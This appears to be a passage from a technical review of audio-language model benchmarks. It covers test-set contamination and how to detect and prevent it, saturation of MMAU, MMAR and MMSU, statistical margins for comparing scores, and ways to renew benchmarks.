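| Web audio, Krist and a little Quest | 18 of 23 (78%) | 48.0% |
| Web audio, Krist and more Quest | 17 of 23 (74%) | 47.3% |
| Web audio and Quest | 14 of 23 (61%) | 66.8% |

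Krist contained matches for 20 of the 23 flagged questions. The three models trained on it did much better on the flagged questions than on the rest, while the model trained without it did slightly worse. If the flagged questions were easier, all four models should have done better on them. With only 23 questions, this evidence is far from conclusive, and the effect on the full score is at most about 2 points. The search also left out the main source of training data, more than 10 million hours of web audio, because its automatic transcripts contain too many errors for reliable matching.

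### Training on the test set

*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) shows how much a score can improve when the training data includes the test set. The task is to turn Swiss German speech into Standard German text. Several wordings are usually correct, so the word error rate depends partly on whether a model uses the tense and word order that the reference texts tend to use.

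Akeret first trained Whisper on 1,367 hours of Swiss speech, most of it from television, with no test material. The error rate on all 5,750 test recordings fell from 28.6% to 25.6%, a gain of 3 points. He then trained a fresh copy of Whisper on the test set alone. On a sample of 200 test recordings, the error rate fell from 25.7% to 13.9%, a gain of almost 12 points. In a preliminary run, Phi-4-multimodal reached 3.9% after the same kind of training. (The paper also puts the gain from legitimate training at 0.08 points, but that figure compares a baseline on the easier sample of 200 with a result on the full set.)

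The experiment doesn't separate memorised answers from learned conventions, because Akeret trained and tested on the same recordings. Training on half of the test set and testing on the other half would have shown how much of the 12 points carries over to unseen sentences.

Shared conventions alone may explain much of a low error rate. Akeret discusses a system by Timmel and colleagues that had a 12.1% error rate on a different Swiss German test. Its training and test sentences were separate, but much of its training data came from the research group that made the test and followed the same conventions. Akeret classes this result as contaminated, but under the definition above it is familiarity. The two systems' results are also only loosely comparable because they used different versions of Whisper and different tests.

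The paper makes a stronger case against another published system, which has an error rate of 17.5%. Its model card lists the test set among the datasets on which the system was "trained and evaluated", but doesn't specify which were used for training. Reading the documentation took far less work than any statistical test and gave clearer grounds for doubt.

### Testing models whose training data are secret

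When developers don't publish their training data, outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, and the evidence is often suggestive but hard to interpret. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)*, Allauzen, Bagby and colleagues (2026) suspected that Gemini models had trained on Speech-MASSIVE, a test of recognising what a speaker wants, because the models scored well and, in conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the answer labels as coming from that family of datasets. They also suspected contamination in MSEB's voice-search questions, because a Gemini embedding model found the right documents much more often than its competitors did.

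None of this establishes leakage, because a model can learn a dataset's label names from a paper that describes it, without seeing any test items. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80% on the intent questions and GPT-4o's audio version scored 68%, but that gap could also reflect a real difference in ability. The researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini, yet they write that they don't know whether the models were trained on Speech-MASSIVE, and outsiders are even less able to find out.

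Sometimes a model produces text that it could hardly have got from the audio. Akeret reports that Whisper responded to the title music of Swiss television programmes with "Untertitel von SWISS TXT", a subtitle credit that nobody speaks. This is good evidence that subtitles from that company were in Whisper's training data, but not that any particular test recording was.

Asking a model to recite test items is a less reliable way to detect contamination. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, point out that closed models have safeguards against reproducing training data word for word, so a model that refuses or recites the items incorrectly may still have been trained on them.

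**Membership inference** relies on subtler signs, such as a model's unusually high confidence on material from its training data. *AudioTrace* (2026) applies this idea to whole audio files and doesn't require the tester to know which questions or captions accompanied a file in training. On three audio-language models, it outperformed methods adapted from earlier work. However, the strength of the signal depended on the training captions, the tester's questions and the details of fine-tuning, and outsiders know only the questions.

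Even a fairly good membership test gives little information about individual clips. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 clips leaked, and a test detects 30% of leaked clips and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 30 clips that leaked and 45 that didn't. The total of 75 is well above the 50 expected if nothing had leaked, so the test could show that the benchmark as a whole is contaminated. But that depends on the false-alarm rate being 5% on these clips. If it is 7.5%, perhaps because they are cleaner than the ones used to calibrate the test, an uncontaminated benchmark would also be expected to produce 75 flags.

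*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested statistical audits on text models and traced their failures mainly to scale and to differences between the benchmark and the comparison data. It concludes that open records of training data remain the most reliable basis for claims about contamination, with statistical tests as supporting evidence. Good comparison data are probably even harder to find for audio, because two collections can differ in microphones, compression and background noise as well as in content.

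Another approach is to reword the questions, since a model that memorised the originals should do worse on the new versions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tested this on text models that the researchers had contaminated on purpose. The measure subtracts the fall seen in a clean model:

$$C = (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reworded}})_{\text{tested}} - (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reworded}})_{\text{clean}}$$

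Training on leaked test items produced an average effect of 19 points, while training on the legitimate training portion produced an effect of −1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. At one of the lower levels of contamination, the average effect was 6 points, and the audit detected contamination in only five of eight models. The audit needs a clean model for comparison because rewording can make the items harder. On the benchmark HellaSwag, it did, and even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items.

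Audio questions would need the same correction, since rewording the options changed scores by 20 points or more in López and colleagues' tests. But the text study could compare each model with its version from before contamination, and nobody outside the company has a clean version of a commercial audio model. Several other models of similar ability could serve as the comparison instead, provided they haven't all trained on the same leaked data. Rewording also leaves the clip unchanged, so this method may fail to detect a model that has memorised the clip with its caption.

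Designers can test whether a model has memorized an answer by changing the recording so that the right answer changes. If a clip has a bell followed by a bark and the question asks which comes first, they can swap the two sounds, and a model that recalls the old answer will still choose the bell. So will a model that guesses from the wording or can't tell the order, so designers should compare the result with those of other models. Such edits suit questions about order, number and loudness better than questions about a speaker's mood.

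### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | What it blocks | What it doesn't block | Cost to openness and reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recordings | Earlier exposure to the clip, its labels and its transcript | Later leaks, once the benchmark is public | None, if speakers agree to release |
| Withheld answers | Direct copying of the answer key | Training on the clips, captions or questions | Outsiders can't check the answers or score models themselves |
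| Private test set | Most routes, if it stays private | Familiar source material; leaks through testing | Outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the test |
| Dated refreshes | Exposure before the model's training ended | Old recordings posted again; later training | Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable |
| Published source list | Accidental training, if developers use the list | Deliberate training | None, and it makes audits easier |

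Making new recordings can be practical if the test is small. To check whether language models correct errors in Frisian speech recognition or just reproduce memorized sentences from public test sets, Hao and colleagues took 103 sentences from a storybook with no electronic version online and had a native speaker write another 100. They then recorded four people reading the sentences, which produced 811 recordings totaling about an hour and a half.

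GPT-5.1 cut the recogniser's error rate from 13.5% to 8.9% on the public Common Voice test and from 21.1% to 13.8% on the new recordings. Both are reductions of about a third, so the improvement on the public test was probably not due to leaked sentences. The comparison can't rule out a small effect, because the two sets differ in speakers and recording conditions, and the new one has only four speakers, all men. The new set is still a better check for leaked text than new recordings of familiar passages would be, because changing the speaker doesn't remove a transcript from the model's training data.

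Withholding a benchmark's answers gives only limited protection against contamination. A developer can have several strong models answer the public questions and train on the answers they agree on. Someone with unlimited submissions can also work out the answers by changing one at a time and watching the score, so the organisers have to restrict submissions. Withholding answers also makes errors in the key harder to find. Sedláček and colleagues could correct 73 reference answers in MMAU's test-mini and MMAR because they had access to the answers.

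A private test set is hard for outsiders to check for contamination. Akeret describes a Swiss German system with a 17.1% error rate on a test set that its makers can't share for licensing reasons, so nobody else can verify the result or check the test for overlap with other training data. Testing a commercial model also makes the test less private, because the recordings and questions have to be sent to the company that runs the model. Designers should use an account whose terms exclude the data from training, and keep a record of which companies have received the test.

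Designers can keep only part of a benchmark secret by publishing a random half of the items and reporting scores on both halves. Because the split is random, the halves should be about equally hard, and a model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. With 500 items in each half and an accuracy of about 70%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 5.7 points, so the comparison can detect heavy contamination but not an advantage of 2 or 3 points. It also can't detect leaks from before publication, because they expose both halves equally.

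Releasing dated editions of a benchmark helps prevent contamination only if the recordings in each edition are new. A video posted this month may contain a song or film scene from decades ago, so designers should record when the audio was made as well as when it appeared online. They also need each model's training cutoff date, which can change when a company updates the model. To compare models across editions, they have to run the older models on the new items, and some of those models may no longer be available.

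Publishing a source list is the easiest defence against contamination. The list should give each clip's origin, start and end times, date, and the corpus and split it came from. Developers can then exclude the material before training, and others can repeat an audit like the one of MMAU. But a list prevents contamination only if developers use it. Udandarao and colleagues note that several developers of language models don't remove test material from their training data, because they can't know every test their models will face. A list also helps anyone who wants to train on the test deliberately, though if the benchmark is public, they could already find most of this information.

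Before writing questions about a candidate clip, designers of a new general benchmark can search for it in the public corpora that developers use most. They can publish the source list, keep a random part of the items private, and let an outside group inspect the private part. About a hundred new recordings of unpublished text are worth adding for the categories where leakage would be most damaging, such as questions about what someone said.

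## Telling when a benchmark is saturated and renewing it

By September 2026, the best models scored about 82% on MMAU, 80% to 84% on MMAR and 83% on MMSU. With scores this high and this close together, it is unclear whether the benchmarks can still rank the leading models, and how much of the rise reflects better listening.

### Scores from publication to late 2026

In the ICLR 2025 version of the MMAU paper, Sakshi and colleagues reported 59.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 52.5% for Qwen2-Audio, the best open model. The table shows the newest scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's come from the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (April 2026), and the rest come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (September 2026).

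| Model | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 81.9% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 81.8% | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 77.2% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.9% | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 59.9% |

The other two benchmarks, MMAR and MMSU, have a similar history. *AudioRSI* lists 65.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMAR and 60.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on MMSU, both about 20 points below the current leaders.

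MMAU-Pro has more room left. Its best score at publication was 59.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wizwand's *Instruction Following and Open-ended question answering on MMAU-Pro*, a page that collects published results, lists 65.3% for a system called MAPO in May 2026. People score 77.9%. A third of MAPO's 6-point gain over Gemini comes from the open-ended questions, on which MAPO scored 85.3% and Gemini 67.5%. Foo and colleagues found that models did as well on those questions without the audio, so this part of the gain is weak evidence of better audio understanding.

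Some of the rise in MMAU scores comes from changes to the test. In May 2025, Sakshi and colleagues released MMAU-v05.15.25, which revised about 25% of the questions and answers and refined about 5% of the audio files. *Alignment Is All You Need* (Zhou, Shao et al., 2026) lists main test set scores that match the leaderboard for this version, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 67.0% and Qwen2-Audio at 57.4%. These are 7 and 5 points above the original figures. Qwen2-Audio is an open model with fixed weights, so its gain must come from the test or from how people ran it. If the revised questions were the only cause, its accuracy on them would have had to rise by about 20 points. That is a lot for clearer wording, so prompts or answer extraction may have changed too. Changes like these could account for up to a third of the 22-point rise in the top score.

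Other models lost points. Mellow, which has 167 million parameters, had a published score of 52.1% but scored 41.5% when *Mizar* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the revised questions with the official scoring program.

MMAU scores also depend on which part of the benchmark researchers use. Sakshi and colleagues intended the 1,000 questions of test-mini for tuning models and the main set of 9,000 for the final test, but many papers report only test-mini. Of the 14 models for which Zhou and colleagues give both scores, 13 did better on test-mini, and the average difference was 1.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads Qwen2.5-Omni on test-mini, 71.8% to 71.5%, but trails it on the main set, 67.4% to 71.0%. The Qwen tables label their scores only "MMAU", so readers can't tell which set or version they refer to.

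Prompts also vary. *SpectCount* (2026), a paper on training models to count sounds, found no official instructions for reproducing MMAU scores, so it chose a different prompt for each model to bring the score close to the published one. It also picked its final checkpoint by accuracy on the 9,000 test questions, which favours checkpoints that did well on them by luck.

Scores with the same name may be calculated differently in different reports. Huang and colleagues report a chain score of 29.0% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on LongAudioSpan, while the September report gives 45.1%. The model's multiple-choice and rubric scores each differ by no more than a point between the two reports. Averaging its accuracies on the three chained questions gives 45.6%, so the later chain score may include credit for correct answers after the first error.

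### Signs of saturation

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best model and the median model is less than 5% of the possible score range. Among the five models in the September report, the gap is 4.7 points on MMAU, 1.3 on MMAR and 1.2 on MMSU, so all three are saturated by this rule. The same five models have a gap of 12.4 points on *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a test with long recordings in several languages.

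The rule works for a first check, but its result for MMAU could easily change. Guessing scores about 26% on MMAU, so the 4.7-point gap is 6.4% of the range above chance, and measuring it that way would put MMAU over the threshold. The result also depends on which models are compared. A benchmark so hard that every model is guessing would count as saturated under the rule, which also ignores the number of questions, even though that number determines how small a gap can be measured.

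Better evidence is a tie between two models that differ clearly on other tests. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus are 0.1 points apart on MMAU and level on MMAR. On LongAudioSpan's open-ended questions, the newer model scores 71.8% and the older one 49.8%. The company that made both models also built LongAudioSpan, but the newer model also leads on Audio MultiChallenge, 71.5% to 57.6%. On meetings from the AliMeeting corpus, the newer model's word error rate is 17% and the older one's is 90%, counting words attributed to the wrong speaker as errors. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) also found a wide gap between the two generations in spoken conversations across ten languages, 60.2% to 38.1%. MMAU and MMAR therefore miss large differences between models, either because their questions have become too easy or because they never covered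 these skills.

A second sign is a score at or above the human baseline. The leading models have reached the 82% that people averaged on MMAU's test-mini, although those people took the test before it was revised. On MMAU-Pro's open-ended questions, MAPO scores 8 points above the human score of 77.3%, but this is probably due more to lenient grading and guessable questions than to better hearing.

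The third sign is that most of the remaining errors come from faulty items. Suppose a share $e$ of the reference answers is wrong and a strong model misses all of those items. They make up more than half of its errors once its accuracy $A$ satisfies

$$1 - A < 2e$$

Sedláček and colleagues corrected 3.0% of the reference answers in MMAU's test-mini and 4.3% in MMAR. At those rates, the thresholds are 94% for MMAU and about 91% for MMAR, the scores at which faulty answers could account for about half of a model's errors. Neither benchmark has reached its threshold. Faulty answers would account for at most a sixth of the best model's errors on MMAU and a quarter on MMAR. Designers can check how many errors come from faulty answers by having people listen to about 100 items that all the leading models miss.

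### How large a lead has to be

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 815 right and model B gets 791, a lead of 2.4 percentage points. Whether that lead reflects a real difference or chance depends on how many questions only one of them gets right.

| | Similar models | Dissimilar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 660 |
| Only A right | 75 | 155 |
| Only B right | 51 | 131 |
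| Both wrong | 134 | 54 |

The standard error of the lead is about the square root of the number of items on which the models disagree. The similar models disagree on 126 items, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × √126, or 22 items, and the lead of 24 items just exceeds it. The dissimilar models disagree on 286 items, which raises the margin to 33 items, so the same lead could easily be chance.

In general, the smallest detectable lead depends on the share of items on which the models disagree and on the size of the test:

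| Items on which the models disagree | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 9,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 2.0 points | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 2.8 points | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 30% | 3.4 points | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |

A true lead of exactly this size would be statistically significant only about half the time. The lead has to be about 1.4 times as large to have an 80% chance of being detected. The table also shows an easy way to get more use out of MMAU, since moving from test-mini to the 9,000-question set cuts the margin to a third.

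Most papers don't publish models' answers to individual items, but the reported accuracies can still rule out a significant difference. On a 1,000-item test, a lead of fewer than six items can't be significant at the 5% level. Even if the models disagreed on only five items and the leader got all five right, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. *AudioRSI*'s lead over Omni-R1 on test-mini, 76.1% to 75.8%, is three items. *AudioRSI* also warns that the Omni-R1 score comes from that model's developers, so the comparison isn't controlled.

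At the other extreme, two models can't disagree on more items than their combined errors. If the September MMAU scores are for test-mini, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus made 181 errors and Gemini 3.8 Flash made 231, so they disagree on at most 412 items and the margin is at most 40 items. The lead of 50 items is therefore significant however their errors overlap. MMAU can still separate some well-known models, even though it is saturated at the top.

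This margin accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 82.2% on MMAU in April and 81.9% in September, and that 0.3-point difference is larger than its lead over Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash.

### When the overall score misleads

A good average can hide a serious weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus score 61.3% and 60.9% on MuLA-Bench. Gemini leads 72.1% to 66.8% on questions where the evidence is in the meaning of the speech, but trails 26.6% to 42.1% where it is in the sound itself. Questions about sound make up about a quarter of the test, so Gemini's 5-point lead on the rest offsets its 15-point deficit on them.

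How badly a model could be doing in a category depends on the category's size. If a category has a share $w$ of the questions and the model's overall accuracy is $A$, its accuracy in the category must be at least

$$\frac{A - (1 - w)}{w}$$

or zero, if that is negative. On MMSU, *AudioRSI* scored 45.6% on perception and 80.5% on reasoning, for an average of 62.5%, which implies that perception makes up about 52% of the questions. A model with the current top score of 83.3% must therefore get at least 68% of the perception questions right. But it could fail every question in a category that makes up 5% of the test.

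Low scores need checking too, because they don't always mean a test is hard. On MMAU's 9,000 questions, two early audio-language models, LTU and Audio Flamingo Chat, score 17.2% and 15.6% with the official scoring program. Guessing would give about 26%, so the models probably gave answers the program couldn't match to an option. On MuLA-Bench, where missing responses count as wrong, Audio Flamingo Next scored 13.6%, partly because it can take in only a limited amount of audio.

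Before treating a low score as room for progress, designers should check what share of outputs have no usable answer, then have people answer a sample of the missed questions to see whether those questions are sound.

### Ways to renew a benchmark

| Method | What it improves | Main risk | Effect on old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the items | Validity | The test may become easier | Models need rescoring or rerunning |
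| Add harder or longer items | Room at the top | The test may measure a different skill | Not comparable |
| Remove items that models solve | Cost, and spread among leaders | Bias against the models used as the filter | Not comparable without weighting |
| Replace the test regularly | Freshness | Difficulty and focus drift | Comparable only through models run on both editions |

**Correcting items** should come first, because every other method works better on valid questions. After the May 2025 revision, Sakshi and colleagues kept the old results on the MMAU website alongside the new ones and asked researchers to cite the version they used. No single adjustment can convert old scores into new ones, because Gemini 2.0 Flash rose by 7 points and Qwen2-Audio by 5, while Mellow fell by 11. Designers can rescore saved answers if only the answer key changes, but they have to run the models again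 if the wording or audio changes.

Unofficial corrections make comparison harder still. For its September report, the Qwen Team corrected a few wrong answers in MathVision, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems. The team's scores should be more accurate as a result, but they come from a slightly different test than everyone else's. Developers who find such errors should publish the item numbers and send them to the benchmark's maintainers.

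**Harder items** restore the gaps between models' scores for a while. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues) renewed an image benchmark by removing questions that text-only models could answer, adding answer options, and putting some questions inside the images. By September 2026, Vals AI had stopped testing new models on MMMU-Pro for its public leaderboard, *MMMU Pro* (2026), because the scores had saturated. The top three scores were between 89.3% and 90.6%.

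Longer recordings make a benchmark harder, but much of the difficulty is in finding the relevant passage, so they don't replace a test of fine hearing. They also may not add much room for improvement on multiple-choice questions. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash already scores 82.7% on LongAudioSpan's ordinary multiple-choice questions, in the same year the benchmark appeared.

Removing solved questions can save effort without changing the ranking if every model answers them correctly, but the remaining questions reflect the weaknesses of the models used to filter them. Suppose models A, B and C each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and designers remove the 700 that A and B both solve. A and B then each score 100 out of 300, while C scores between 100 and 300, depending on how many of the removed questions it had solved.

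| Original questions | Number | A right | B right | C right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B solve (removed) | 700 | 700 | 700 | 630 |
| Only A solves | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Only B solves | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| Neither solves | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On the remaining 300 questions, A and B each score 33% and C scores 57%. C looks far better, although all three were equally accurate on the full test. The filter kept every question that A or B got wrong, but it removed 70 of the 200 that C got wrong.

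Filtering also raises the proportion of faulty questions. If 40 of the original questions had wrong reference answers that neither A nor B matched, all 40 would remain, and their share would rise from 4% to 13%. People should therefore check the reference answers again after any filtering.

Designers can avoid most of the bias by keeping a random sample of the solved questions and giving them more weight. In this example, they could keep 140 of the 700 and count each one five times. On average, C would get 126 of them right, for a weighted total of 170 + 5 × 126 = 800, the same as on the full test. This shrinks the benchmark from 1,000 questions to 440 but makes the margin of error somewhat larger. It would also help to use several unrelated models as the filter and leave them out of the published ranking.

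The objection is much weaker when designers remove questions that models solve without the audio. Those questions are poor tests of listening no matter which model solves them this way, whereas a question that a model solves by listening is a valid test.

The DCASE challenge, a yearly competition in sound recognition, regularly replaces its test. *Multi-Domain Audio Question Answering Benchmark Toward Acoustic Content Reasoning* (2025) describes the 2025 test, which has separate sets on animal sounds, the timing of events and more complex questions. The 2026 test, described in *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors* (2026), focuses on questions with several options that seem plausible without the audio. New questions limit leakage, but the purpose of the test also changed, so scores from the two years are not directly comparable.

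Scores can drop on a new test even if it doesn't demand better hearing. Li, Han and colleagues tested their own small model, Mizar, on MMAU and on ADQA-clean, a set of 1,577 questions written to depend on the audio. It scored 52.9% on MMAU and 36.0% on ADQA-clean. With silence in place of the recordings, it scored 44.7% and 28.0%, so hearing the audio added about 8 points on both tests. For this model, nearly all of the drop came from removing clues in the text.

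To track results over time, designers can keep a few hundred corrected questions the same in every edition and replace the rest. They should run at least five or six open models with fixed weights, including some of the highest-scoring ones, on both the old and new editions. If all of those models' scores change by a similar amount, readers can roughly compare results across editions. If not, designers should report the two sets of scores separately.

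A benchmark that can no longer rank the leading models may still rank weaker ones. For example, Mizar, which has only 159 million parameters, leads Mellow by 11 points on MMAU's main test set, far more than the margin of error. Maintainers can stop running such a benchmark on the largest models, as Vals AI did with MMMU-Pro, and keep the questions and scoring program available for people who build small models.
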